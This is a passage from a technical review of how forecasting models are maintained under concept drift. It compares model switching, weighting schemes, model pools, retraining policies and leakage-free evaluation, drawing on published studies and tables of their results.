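Refitting the main model may require more data than the new regime has produced. Until enough data arrives, a simpler model can be the better choice, even if it was less accurate before the change and will be less accurate again after the refit.

### What the naive forecast offers after a shift

Before c rises in the example series, the naive forecast is slightly less accurate than the fitted model (a one-step MSE of 1.11 against 1). After the rise, it soon overtakes the frozen model:

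| Steps since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Naive forecast | 2.11 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.11 |

The naive forecast is more accurate from the second step on. By the time a cumulative sum triggers an alarm, after about ten steps, switching cuts the MSE by 0.87. A smaller shift also justifies switching if it moves the mean by more than 1.67.

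Whether switching beats refitting depends on how many parameters the refit estimates. Re-estimating c alone matches the naive forecast's accuracy after about ten points, but a refit of ten parameters has an MSE of about 1 + 10/n and needs about 90 points. For a daily series, the naive forecast would therefore be more accurate for about the first three months.

Switching also does little harm if the alarm is false. The naive forecast then raises the error by about 0.11 per step, whereas after a real alarm it lowers the error by 0.89. Switching therefore reduces the error on average if more than one alarm in nine is real. After a false alarm, refitting c on the last ten errors doubles the MSE.

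The stand-in model has to suit the series. The plain naive forecast does very poorly on a series with a strong daily cycle. The seasonal naive forecast recovers more slowly from a jump in level, because with daily data and a weekly season, it repeats values from the old level for a week.

### The error intersection approach

Baier, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Concept Drifts in Regression Problems*, tested this kind of switching on hourly demand for yellow taxis in the 20 busiest zones of New York. This method differs from the switching scheme, which chooses between updating and retraining. The main model was a small neural network, and the stand-in was the naive forecast. The network's inputs were the zone, the weekday, the time of day and year, demand in the last 24 hours, and demand at the same hour and weekday in the last four weeks.

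After each hour, the rule updates a moving average of each model's errors over the last six hours, giving more weight to the newest. The model with the lower average makes the next forecast. The rule switches models whenever the two error curves cross, which is how it got its name.

The test ran from January 2012 to June 2018, and Baier and colleagues refitted the network once a year. For comparison, they also tried switching models whenever a drift detector raised an alarm, and taking a weighted average of the two forecasts.

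| Policy | Switches | RMSE | sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast alone | – | 115.87 | 13.80 |
| Network alone | – | 50.48 | 6.01 |
| Weighted average | – | 58.38 | 6.75 |
| Switching on Page-Hinkley alarms | 1,811 | 82.18 | 9.79 |
| Switching on ADWIN alarms | 70 | 97.66 | 11.64 |
| Switching on EDDM alarms | 30 | 112.78 | 13.47 |
| Error intersection | 365 | 50.37 | 5.98 |

Error intersection was the only policy that beat the network alone, and only by 0.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but with more than 1.1 million forecasts even a tiny difference would be. The overall gain is small because the rule chose the naive forecast in only 706 of 56,951 hours. In those hours it cut the RMSE by 8.4%, from 82.21 to 75.31.

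Most of the affected days have an obvious cause. When Hurricane Sandy reached New York on 29 October 2012, the rule used the naive forecast for 22 of the 24 hours, and the day's RMSE fell by 24.4. On Christmas Day 2012, it used the naive forecast for 17 hours. Baier and colleagues deliberately excluded weather and holidays from the network's inputs, so switching might help less with a network that included them. They also found days with no obvious cause, such as 1 August 2013, for which nobody would have thought to add an input.

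### Why an alarm about one model is not enough

All three detectors gave far worse results than never switching. Baier and colleagues suggest that this is because each detector tracks the errors of only one model. That model can get worse, and correctly trigger an alarm, while the other gets even worse. For instance, if the noise in the example series doubles, both models' errors grow by the same factor, so the alarm is correct but the frozen model is still the better one.

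A second problem with using alarms as a toggle is that each alarm switches to the other model, so a single false or missed alarm leaves the wrong model in use until the next one. The RMSEs in the table suggest this happened often. If all hours were about equally hard to forecast, the naive model must have been in use roughly 40% of the time with Page-Hinkley, 65% with ADWIN and over 90% with EDDM. EDDM switched only 30 times in six and a half years, which left few chances to correct a wrong switch.

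The idea of comparing two models comes from classification. In *Paired learners for concept drift*, Bach and Maloof (2008) ran a stable learner with a long memory beside a reactive learner trained only on recent examples. If the reactive learner starts to do better, the old examples have probably become misleading, and the method retrains the stable learner. The stable learner makes all the predictions because it is more accurate while a concept lasts. On two synthetic and three real problems, the pair did as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory. The error intersection approach also compares two models, but it can use the weaker one for predictions and retrains neither.

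An alarm can still be useful as the start of a trial. DriftSurf, a classification method by Gibbons and co-authors (2020), uses a sensitive detector that catches most drifts but also gives many false alarms. An alarm only moves the system into a "reactive state", which filters out most false alarms before they do any harm.

### The window, the margin and the way back

Anyone who sets up a switch has to choose how many recent errors to compare, how much lower the challenger's errors must be, and when to return to the main model.

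Six hours was enough for the taxi data because the two models differ so much in accuracy in ordinary hours. In the example series they are nearly equally accurate, and six errors are too few to tell them apart. With a six-step window and no margin, the naive forecast would have the lower average squared error in roughly a third of comparisons even when nothing has changed, so the system would switch back and forth unnecessarily.

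A longer window and a margin prevent most of this. Suppose the naive forecast takes over only if its MSE over the last 20 steps is at least 0.3 lower than the frozen model's. On stable data, fewer than one comparison in a hundred would meet that condition by chance. After c rises, the naive forecast typically reaches the required lead in about 11 steps, only slightly later than a cumulative sum would raise an alarm.

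Switching back needs a smaller margin than 0.3, because the frozen model's lead is only 0.11 if c returns to its old value. Requiring a lead of 0.3 would keep the naive forecast in use for a long time. It is better to switch back as soon as the frozen model is ahead at all over the last 20 steps. While the shift lasts, this would happen by chance in only about 3% of comparisons, and switching back late does little harm anyway. If the shift is permanent, the model to switch to is the refitted one, which can run in the background until it passes the same test.

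The taxi study had 365 switches and 706 hours with the naive forecast, so an average spell with that forecast lasted about four hours. Switching that often is harmless if a program uses the forecasts, but it could be a nuisance for people who plan staff or stock from them, and they may prefer a wider margin.

The comparison also needs true values, which arrived after an hour in the taxi study. With a 96-step horizon, a rule that scores only complete forecasts would have reacted to the January 2015 blizzard days after the snow stopped. Comparing the two models on their one-step errors avoids this delay, but a model that is better one step ahead may not be better 96 steps ahead.

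### Pools of stored models

A naive forecast is a reasonable fallback when conditions are new. If earlier conditions return, as with a holiday season or a factory that alternates between two products, a model trained on them earlier should do better. The system then has to store several models, identify which one fits current conditions, and decide when to add or drop one.

Liu and colleagues describe a classification method that stores a data sample with each classifier. After a drift, it runs a statistical test to check whether the new data match a stored sample, and if they do, the method reuses that sample's classifier. Dynamic weighted majority, another classification method, uses prediction errors instead of comparing data. It adds a model when the models' combined prediction is wrong, lowers the weight of each model that errs, and drops a model whose weight gets too small.

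For forecasting, Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, keep only two numbers to recognise a pattern, the mean and the standard deviation of recent values. This avoids storing old data, which may be private. The pool works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the newest input window.
2. Find the stored model whose own pair of numbers is closest, and use it for the forecast. These numbers combine a long-run average with a faster-moving one, so they can follow slow drift.
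3. If the window's mean is more than three standard deviations from that model's mean, copy the model and assign the new numbers to the copy. From then on, the copy learns from the new data, at a higher learning rate to begin with. A recently created model can't split until it has made a minimum number of forecasts.
4. Drop a model if the time since its last forecast exceeds a set multiple of the number of forecasts it has made. A model that came from a brief burst of noise soon disappears, while a much-used one can sit idle for longer.

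Because the new model starts as a copy, it keeps the patterns that still hold, such as the daily pattern. The rule for dropping models is risky for rare events. A model for the Christmas peak is used for a few weeks and then not needed for eleven months, so it may be dropped before the next peak. Zhan and colleagues suggest moving dropped models to disk.

The pool was tested with seven forecasters on eight datasets, and true values arrived only after the full horizon. The table gives the change in MSE compared with the same forecaster without a pool.

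| Data | TCN | PatchTST | iTransformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | −10.2% | −4.3% | −7.0% | −2.6% |
| Transformer, hourly, first | −0.8% | −1.8% | −0.8% | −8.7% |
| Transformer, hourly, second | −11.4% | −5.2% | −0.9% | −3.2% |
| Transformer, 15-minute, first | −18.4% | −5.0% | −2.6% | −11.5% |
| Transformer, 15-minute, second | −2.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −3.4% |
| Exchange rates | −23.9% | −5.6% | −4.7% | −7.4% |
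| Traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather | +1.4% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.4% |

The reduction of "over 20%" reported in the abstract occurs only with the TCN, an older convolutional network, on exchange rates. The TCN's average reduction over the eight datasets is about 8%.

On the traffic data, the pool made no difference with any of the seven forecasters. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as robustness, because the pool did not react to small fluctuations. But road traffic has some of the clearest recurring patterns in the collection, such as weekdays and weekends. A mean and a standard deviation can't represent a daily profile, so the pool would also miss an evening peak that moves by an hour.

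Three standard deviations is also a high threshold. If the pool used the example series' standard deviation of 1.67, it would add a model only when the mean had moved by more than 5, which is the size of the shift in the example. It would not detect a shift half that size, even though the naive forecast would already beat the frozen model.

### Fitting specialists on the spot

Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, store old data instead of old models. They observe that the most recent data are often the wrong data to rely on. For example, the change from Friday to Saturday resembles the same change a week earlier more than it resembles the change from Thursday to Friday. At some moments in a traffic dataset, a linear regression fitted to four examples, each a week apart, beat PROCEED, which estimates drift from the newest inputs.

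Their system, DynaME, builds several such specialists for every forecast:

1. Find the strongest cycles in recent history with a Fourier transform, for example 24 and 168 hours.
2. For each cycle, collect a handful of past examples at that spacing (one week ago, two weeks ago and so on).
3. Fit a linear regression to each set. The inputs are features from the main neural network, and a penalty keeps the weights small, since there are far more features than examples.
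4. Let a small gating network assign a weight to each specialist and to the main network's own forecast.
5. If recent errors depart sharply from their moving average, shift the weight towards the main network.

The last step handles unprecedented changes, when relying on old examples makes all the specialists inaccurate at once. It computes a danger signal d between 0 and 1 from the squared gap between the latest MSE and its average, then moves a share γ = β + d(1 − β) of the total weight to the main network, where β is the minimum share. With β = 0.2 and d = 0.5, 60% of the weight moves. Because the gap is squared, an unusually low error also raises d, which seems unintended but does little harm.

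DynaME had the lowest MSE in 44 of 45 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon. The exception was traffic at 24 steps with iTransformer, where ordinary incremental updates did slightly better. With PatchTST, DynaME's average MSE was about 5% lower than PROCEED's. Each step took nearly twice as long as with ordinary updates.

Removing the danger signal raised PatchTST's MSE on electricity use from 4.07 to 4.91, higher than the 4.23 from ordinary updates without specialists. The signal has to wait for complete forecasts, so the specialists can keep making predictions worse for a whole horizon after an unprecedented change.

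### Weighting instead of switching

Using a weighted average of two forecasts avoids having to choose one of them. In the example series, an equal average of the frozen model and the naive forecast has an MSE of 1.03 before the shift and 1.28 once the series has settled after it. This approach requires no drift detection, and the error rises much less than with the frozen model alone. Weights based on recent performance can reduce the error further.

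The classic method multiplies each forecaster's weight by exp(−η · loss) after every step, where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Over a long period, this does almost as well as the best single forecaster. But it adapts slowly when the best forecaster changes, because each weight depends on all past losses. Suppose forecaster A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1 at each of 50 steps, and then they swap. With η = 1, B's weight is about e^(−50) at the swap, and it takes another 50 steps to equal A's.

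Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this with a second operation. Their fixed-share algorithm does two things after each step, for n forecasters:

v(i) = w(i) · exp(−η · loss(i))

w(i) ← (1 − α) · v(i) + α · (sum of the other forecasters' v) / (n − 1)

It then rescales the weights and moves a small share α of each forecaster's weight to the others, so no weight can shrink to zero. With α = 0.01, B's weight never falls below about 1.6%, and B has more than half the weight within four steps of the swap instead of 50. The drawback is that a little weight always stays on the worse forecaster.

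Even in the worst case, the algorithm's extra loss over ℓ steps is at most of order k·log n + k·log(ℓ/k), compared with someone who knew in advance the best moments for k switches among n models. This bound grows with the number of switches but only slowly with the length of the stream. For losses between 0 and 1, Herbster and Warmuth also give a variant whose extra loss doesn't depend on the length.

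The share α is in effect a guess at how often the best forecaster changes, like the hazard rate in Bayesian changepoint detection. *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* (Bousquet) shows how to tune α automatically, but the memory required grows with the length of the stream.

With η = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the naive forecast in the example series would hold roughly a fifth of the weight in stable periods, adding about 0.01 to the MSE. After c rises, it would overtake the frozen model in about six steps. This quick switch is worth the small increase in error, and the method needs only two lines of arithmetic.

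### Two simple schemes for forecasting

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed two weighting methods inspired by the error intersection approach, which they wrongly list as a classification method. Both combine a model trained on the last 200 observations of each series with a model trained on all the data.

Error contribution weighting uses only the latest squared errors. If a is the squared error of the full-history model and p that of the recent one, the recent model's next weight is

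w = a / (a + p)

If the recent model has an error of 1 and the other model has an error of 3, weighting by inverse squared error gives the recent model 90% of the weight. One lucky forecast is enough to produce that gap, so the weights jump around even when nothing has changed.

Gradient descent weighting starts both weights at 0.5 and adjusts them in small steps. If e is the error of the combined forecast and ŷ(i) the forecast of model i, each weight changes by

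w(i) ← w(i) + 2η · ŷ(i) · e, with η = 0.01.

The formula in the original uses the squared error instead of e, which must be a slip, because with positive forecasts the weights could then only rise. The weights don't have to add up to one. If the models forecast 1.2 and 1.0 and the true value is 1.3, both weights go up slightly, so the method corrects a shared bias as well as choosing between the models. But a suitable learning rate depends on the units. With forecasts of 12 and 10 and a true value of 13, a single update would move the combined forecast for that point from 11 to 20.8, so anyone who uses this method should rescale the series first.

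The tests used LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, to forecast 2,000 simulated series for each kind of drift. The table gives the mean RMSE.

| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single LightGBM model | 0.738 | 0.624 | 0.900 |
| Best statistical model | 0.552 | 0.560 | 0.785 |
| Error contribution weighting | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.772 |
| Gradient descent weighting | 0.406 | 0.363 | 0.717 |

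Gradient descent weighting clearly performs best. Error contribution weighting performs about as well as simple statistical models, and slightly worse for sudden drift. It is less clear how much we can learn about drift from these results. In Liu and colleagues' description of the sudden case, each series joins two runs of the same autoregressive process with different starting values, so the relation between past and next values may hardly have changed. Each weighting method also averages four combinations of models, which gives it an advantage over the single models.

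### OneNet

*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) weights the forecasts of two neural networks that keep learning. One network forecasts each variable from its own past, and the other also uses the relations between variables. Which network forecast better changed many times within the same dataset.

OneNet keeps the classic slow weights and adds a correction from a small network that takes the latest forecasts and outcomes as input. The developers describe this as reinforcement learning, but they train the small network simply to reduce the error of the combined forecast. They report an average MSE 53% lower than the best earlier method's.

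That result assumed that the true values for the whole horizon arrive before the next forecast. In practice they arrive later, so OneNet lacks the very recent errors it depends on. In the tests of the Continuous Evolution Pool, which enforced this delay, OneNet had a higher MSE than a plain TCN on six of eight datasets. On exchange rates the error more than doubled, from 0.54 to 1.13.

### ELF, a light model beside a frozen one

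Weighting suits foundation models well, because refitting one is expensive and a second model can supply what the first lacks. ELF, by Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, leaves the foundation model untouched and puts a linear model next to it. Every 200 steps it does the following:

1. Refit the linear model on all the data from the series so far. The model works on the frequencies of the input window and ignores the highest ones, which makes it smaller. A shortcut from matrix algebra updates the earlier solution instead of starting again.
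2. Compute a slow weight for the foundation model from all past losses, and a fast weight from the most recent ones, both by the classic exponential rule.
3. Compare how well the slow and fast weights would have done, and mix them accordingly.
4. Use the result to average the two forecasts until the next update.

The table shows the mean absolute scaled error for 96-step forecasts. This measure divides the absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the input window.

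| Data | TTM | With ELF | Chronos | With ELF | Moirai | With ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hourly, first | 1.081 | 1.067 | 1.120 | 1.057 | 1.168 | 1.082 |
| Weather | 1.205 | 1.162 | 1.697 | 1.159 | 1.720 | 1.217 |
| Electricity use | 1.106 | 1.012 | 1.015 | 0.961 | 1.303 | 1.028 |
| Traffic | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.746 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.735 |

Lee and colleagues tested ELF with five foundation models and nine datasets, and it reduced the error in every combination they tried. An update took 0.38 seconds on two processors. Fine-tuning TTM, the smallest kind of foundation model in the test, took about 2,500 times as long and gave less accurate forecasts.

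On the weather data, the three models perform very differently on their own but similarly with ELF, so much of the combined forecast's accuracy there must come from the linear model. Lee and colleagues also found that the foundation model's weight usually falls over time, as the linear model is trained on more of the series. Part of the gain therefore comes from learning the particular series, which would help even without drift. The foundation models tested were early or small versions, and ELF may improve newer ones less.

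Other recent methods correct a frozen model without running a full alternative model alongside it. *COSA* adds a linear correction to the forecast and a gate that controls how much of it to apply. *An Adaptive Framework for Robust Energy Forecasting under Concept Drift* (Marcato, Santecchia and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's inputs. In its forecasts of nuclear power output, a small online learner infers changes in capacity and passes them to a fixed regression model. This cut the RMSE by up to 10%. All these methods have to follow real changes without also following noise and outliers, which *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) treats as the central problem of online adaptation.

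### When a combination does worse than its members

Cao, He and colleagues (2025), in *An online probabilistic combination framework for power load forecasting under concept-drifting scenarios*, found that averaging forecasts is unsafe under drift, though forecasters tend to regard it as safe. On electricity load in three cities, standard combinations sometimes did worse than the individual models in them, a result they call "combination failure". The performance of traditional combinations dropped by 12% under drift. Their own method, which keeps updating the combination, was 14% more accurate than the best single model.

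The simplest reason an average can be less accurate than a single model is that a bad member keeps its weight. In the example series, the equal average has an MSE of 1.28 after the shift, compared with 1.11 for the naive forecast alone. In the taxi study, the weights responded to recent errors, but the much weaker naive forecast still got some weight in nearly every forecast, and the average was 16% worse than the network alone. Similarly, when Hong and colleagues replaced DynaME's gating network with a plain average of all the specialists, the average was less accurate on three of five datasets than ordinary updates without specialists.

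If the weights in a combination of forecasters are fixed, nonnegative and sum to one, its MSE can't exceed that of its worst member. This bound can fail when the weights change over time. Suppose one forecaster's losses alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other's alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. Each has an average loss of 0.5, but a rule that puts all the weight on the last step's winner has a loss of 1 at every step after the first.

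Feedback delay can produce the same effect. If one model is better on weekdays and the other at weekends, and the newest complete forecast is four days old, Saturday's weights depend on how the models did from Tuesday onwards. The weekend's results then arrive well into the working week. A gate that takes the day of the week as an input would avoid this, because it can learn which model is better on Saturdays without waiting for this Saturday's errors.

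## Testing a maintenance policy on past data

An operator with a year or two of stored data can test maintenance policies before relying on one. The operator replays the data once under each policy, feeding the forecaster each value as if it had just arrived. The main difficulty is matching the delays of live use. If true values or retrained models become available too early in the replay, a policy that reacts quickly will look better than it is.

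### How to replay a stream

1. Pick a start date and train one forecaster on the data before it. Give every policy a copy of this model and the same later data.
2. At each step, issue a forecast using only information that existed at that moment.
3. Release true values only when they would have arrived. At time t, the newest complete forecast is the one issued at t − H, or at t − H − ℓ if collecting and checking the data takes another ℓ steps.
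4. Let the policy decide from the released errors, and charge each retraining to its budget if it has one.
5. When a retraining starts, keep the old model in service until the training time and the deployment time have both passed. The new model may learn only from values released before its training began.
6. Score every forecast, including those from the waiting period. Record how many retrainings took place, when, and how much computing they used.
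7. Repeat from several start dates. Choose thresholds on the early ones and compare policies on the later ones.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when the model uses external variables. A load model should receive the weather forecast available at the time, not the temperatures measured afterwards, and official figures should appear as first published. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for rebuilding past data as they stood at each date, accounting for revisions.

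For step 3, *Adapt Only When It Pays* (Wang, 2026) queues each pending forecast with its due date but without its true value. Automated tests check that any attempt to read a true value early fails. For step 7, Hornung and colleagues' general rule is that test data should reflect the new observations the model will face, so the start dates should cover similar conditions.

Delayed values can also make an incremental update overcorrect if it uses the errors of the original forecasts. Suppose the example forecaster updates its estimate of c with a learning rate of 0.1, but each one-step error arrives 48 steps late. After the true c rises by 1, the model makes 48 forecasts that are too low by 1 on average before the first correction. When those errors arrive, each raises the estimate by 0.1 on average, for a total of 4.8 instead of the 1 needed. Zhao and Shen avoid this by recomputing the old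 forecast with the current parameters and using the error of the recomputed forecast for the update.

Latency, the total time to train and deploy a model, can add more error than slow detection. Suppose an alarm comes ten steps after c rises, and a refit on the errors from those ten steps takes 25 steps to train and deploy. The table shows the total squared error in the 200 steps after the change, excluding the unavoidable error from noise.

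| Policy | Extra squared error |
|---|---|
| Never retrain | 200 |
| Retrain, new model ready at once | 29 |
| Retrain, new model ready after 25 steps | 52 |
| Retrain, with the naive forecast filling the 25 steps | 29 |
| Naive forecast throughout | 25 |

A replay that ignored latency would measure just over half of the retraining policy's actual extra error. The naive forecast performs best here because the refit used only ten errors. In a longer replay, the naive forecast would lose its lead because it adds 0.11 of error per step even when nothing changes, and a second refit on more data would beat it.

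### Baselines

Every replay needs three baselines. A model that is never retrained shows whether maintenance helps. A fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings as the policy, as in PILOT's equal-budget test, shows whether the policy's timing helps. The naive forecast shows whether the forecaster is worth maintaining.

Published comparisons often omit the naive forecast, though including it can change the conclusion. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, tested four methods that adapt a frozen forecaster while it is in use. On the second hourly transformer dataset, the naive forecast had an MSE of 1.12, compared with 1.37 for the frozen model and 1.39 to 1.73 for the four methods. On 15-minute data from a transformer, the plain naive forecast did badly (1.80), but the seasonal naive forecast (0.96) beat the frozen model (1.52) and three of the four methods.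 Including both the plain and seasonal naive forecasts is therefore safest.

Wang adds two more baselines, updates at random times and updates at every opportunity until the computing budget runs out. All policies in the main comparisons had the same budget. The tested policy updated a small correction to a frozen forecaster only when a released forecast had led to an unusually costly decision. In one task, the forecast determined how many bicycles to reserve, and a shortage cost a different amount from an equal surplus. The policy had lower decision costs than constant, scheduled and drift-triggered updates in all 20 test periods, but its MSE was higher.

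The unequal costs may explain the higher MSE. In a similar task with electricity transformer data, a shortage cost four times as much as an equal surplus. The best reserve is then the level that demand stays below 80% of the time, which is usually above average demand. If bicycle shortages also cost more than surpluses, updating mainly after costly decisions would probably push the forecasts upwards, lowering the costs but raising the MSE. A fixed upward adjustment might have much the same effect, so it would be a useful extra baseline. A replay should score policies by the cost that matters to the user and also report ordinary accuracy.

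### A study of budgets and latency

Sawan Dasari's *When to Retrain* (August 2026) applies most of these rules to classification, in 3,933 runs. The synthetic streams have 10,000 cases each, with drift starting at case 5,000. The real streams have 50,000 cases each and come from two datasets: LUFlow, where the task is to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious, and LendingClub, where the task is to classify loans as repaid or defaulted.

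The drift was sudden, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with a switch every 1,000 cases in the synthetic streams. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. Latency was 11, 105 or 520 steps in the main runs, and 3 or 2,050 in additional ones. Besides never retraining, there were three policies:

- Periodic retraining spread the budget evenly over the stream.
- The error threshold triggered retraining when the error rate over recent cases was too high. On the synthetic data, the limit was 27% over the last 200 cases.
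- ADWIN triggered retraining when it detected a change in the errors.

The classifier was a linear model. Between retrainings, it made a small update after every case in half of the comparison and stayed frozen in the other half. The table shows its accuracy after the drift began.

| Data | Between retrainings | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Updated | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
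| | Frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| LUFlow | Updated | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| | Frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| LendingClub | Updated | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| | Frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

When the model was updated after every case, none of the 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a practical difference, which Dasari defined as more than 2 percentage points and more than half a standard deviation. Retraining latency had no effect either, because the model had usually adapted before a retrained one was ready. Without the updates, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed a practical difference, and periodic retraining was the most accurate policy on all three datasets. On LendingClub, a frozen model with periodic retraining was about as accurate as one updated after every case.

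The ranking depended on the type of drift. These are the results for the frozen model on synthetic data:

| Policy | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining beat ADWIN by 9 points under sudden drift and by 16 under gradual drift. Under recurring drift, both triggers (ADWIN and the error threshold) beat periodic retraining, probably because they react soon after each change in the data, while a fixed schedule does so only by coincidence. But even the error threshold's lead of 4 points could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

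### Why the triggers lost

The error-threshold policy used most of its retraining budget on noise, with 66% to 77% of its retrainings coming before the drift. When the drift was sudden and the latency was 11 steps, it used the whole budget before the drift, and its accuracy after the drift was 49.3%, about the same as without retraining.

The threshold was too low for its window. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the standard error over 200 cases is about 3 points, so a threshold of 27% is only about one standard error above normal. Dasari also tried 35% during calibration, but chose 27% by a procedure that favoured fast detection once false alarms looked rare. A threshold of 35% would have caused far fewer false alarms, and would probably still have caught the sudden drift within about 100 cases, because the frozen model's error rate roughly doubled.

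ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, even with a frozen model. If the window size of 500 cases listed in the settings was the maximum length, the basic ADWIN formula requires the averages of the two halves to differ by about 24 percentage points to detect drift. The sudden drift raised the error rate by about 27 points, which was barely enough. Under gradual drift, the two halves would have differed by only about 7 points at any time. A window that can keep growing would have had a better chance of detecting it.

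Latency can also waste a budget, because no retraining can start while another is in progress. With 20 retrainings in 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If each takes 520 steps, the next due date always passes before the new model is ready, so only every second retraining takes place. In general, if retrainings are due every P steps and each takes T steps, a budget of K shrinks to about

K / ⌈T/P⌉

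where the brackets mean rounding up. With T = 2,050 and P = 500, only about four of 20 retrainings remain.

With periodic retraining, moving from the lowest to the highest of the three main latencies reduced accuracy by less than 1 point under sudden and gradual drift, and by 4.9 points under recurring drift. After a single lasting change, one retraining on new data recovers most of the lost accuracy, so missing some of the other retrainings has little effect.

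High latency raised the error threshold's accuracy under sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the long waits kept it from using up its budget early. That is slightly above the 70.3% that periodic retraining averaged over all three latencies. A minimum wait between retrainings might have removed most of periodic retraining's advantage under sudden drift, and it is much easier to add than a better detector.

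### Which lessons carry over to forecasting

The budget arithmetic and the warning about thresholds close to the normal error apply to any model. However, a forecaster's signed errors contain more information than a count of mistakes and allow faster detection at the same false alarm rate. Periodic retraining is also hard to beat in forecasting, judging by PILOT's small lead over it.

The large gaps between policies probably don't carry over to most forecasters. Dasari injected artificial drift into the real streams as well as the synthetic ones. On LUFlow, the frozen model's accuracy fell to 28.7%, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the old relation must have been largely reversed. Few forecasters face such an extreme change, and many can partly adjust to a change because their inputs reflect it. Each real dataset also provided only three different streams, too few for reliable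 significance tests.

The finding about constant updates is the least certain to carry over to forecasting, because the classifier was linear and had no feedback delay. Many published results that seemed to show constant updates working well in forecasting came from tests that gave the model the true values before they would have been available.

### Information leakage in online forecasting

*Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) explains the error with a model that uses five values to forecast the next four. In the usual test, the model at step 10 receives the values from steps 3 to 7 and forecasts steps 8 to 11, although steps 8 to 10 have already happened. At step 11 it trains on the true values for steps 8 to 11. It then forecasts steps 9 to 12, so it has already trained on three of the four values it is forecasting.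 With a horizon of 48, it has already trained on 47 of the 48.

In the corrected test, the model at step 10 receives steps 6 to 10 and forecasts steps 11 to 14. The complete forecast can't be scored before step 14, and until then the model may learn only from values that have arrived. Zhan and colleagues remove the overlap differently, by moving the forecast origin forward a whole horizon at a time. That is simpler but gives the model far fewer forecasts to learn from.

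Lau and colleagues then tested ordinary incremental updates with the proper delay. They also tested their own method, DSOF, which trains on small batches of recent complete examples and updates a small second network with values as they arrive. The table gives the MSE for 48-step forecasts.

| Data | Forecaster | Frozen | Delayed updates | DSOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hourly, second | DLinear | 3.39 | 6.25 | 3.08 |
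| | FSNet | 23.41 | 5.36 | 5.32 |
| | PatchTST | 6.57 | 5.72 | 4.47 |
| Traffic | DLinear | 0.77 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| | FSNet | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| | PatchTST | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled DLinear's error on both datasets. They helped the other two forecasters, but on the transformer data neither became as accurate as a frozen DLinear. Much of the damage to DLinear came from learning from one example at a time, since training on batches alone reduced its error on the transformer data to 3.26. DSOF also made one forecaster worse. On electricity use, iTransformer with DSOF was less accurate than the frozen version at all three horizons tested. *Act Now* (2024) had warned that without leakage, a model has few complete examples to learn from, and updating it may damage its forecasts.

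The size of the distortion varies a lot between methods. For 96-step forecasts on the same transformer data, Zhao and Shen found that OneNet had an MSE of 0.99 with leakage and 8.26 without it, which is worse than the 6.02 of a frozen convolutional network. PatchTST was less affected, and ordinary delayed updates still improved on its frozen version in all 15 combinations of dataset and horizon, by between 0.5% and 27%. Updating can therefore still help without leakage, but many of the published gains were too large.

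Fentazi and colleagues audited newer methods, which leave the forecaster frozen and update a small add-on. They ran the published code of TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA but withheld the true values until all 24 forecast steps had passed. They also ran a version of ELF, which combines the frozen model with a simple linear one. The table gives the MSE.

| Data | Seasonal naive | Frozen | Best of the four | Worst of the four | ELF |
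|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 15-minute, first | 0.963 | 1.524 | 0.617 | 1.502 | 0.562 |
| Transformer, hourly, second | 1.484 | 1.373 | 1.386 | 1.734 | 1.065 |
| Weather | 1.768 | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.787 | 0.610 |
| Electricity use | 6.456 | 4.755 | 4.807 | 6.622 | – |
| Traffic | 0.783 | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.460 | – |

On the 15-minute data, all four methods had a lower average error than the frozen model, and DynaTTA reduced it by 60%. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%, and at least one method was significantly worse than the frozen model on each. Longer delays in receiving true values can increase the error. When true values for the hourly transformer data arrived after 96 steps instead of 24, COSA's MSE rose from 1.73 to 2.13.

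Fentazi and colleagues measured the effect of the leakage on simple correctors. One corrects each forecast by a running average of past errors. In the worst case, its MSE was 110% higher without leakage than with it. Delay also hurts rules that always use the model with the lowest past loss, because they keep a failing model in use until the bad results arrive. On weather data, one such rule had an MSE of 10.52, compared with 1.41 for the frozen model.

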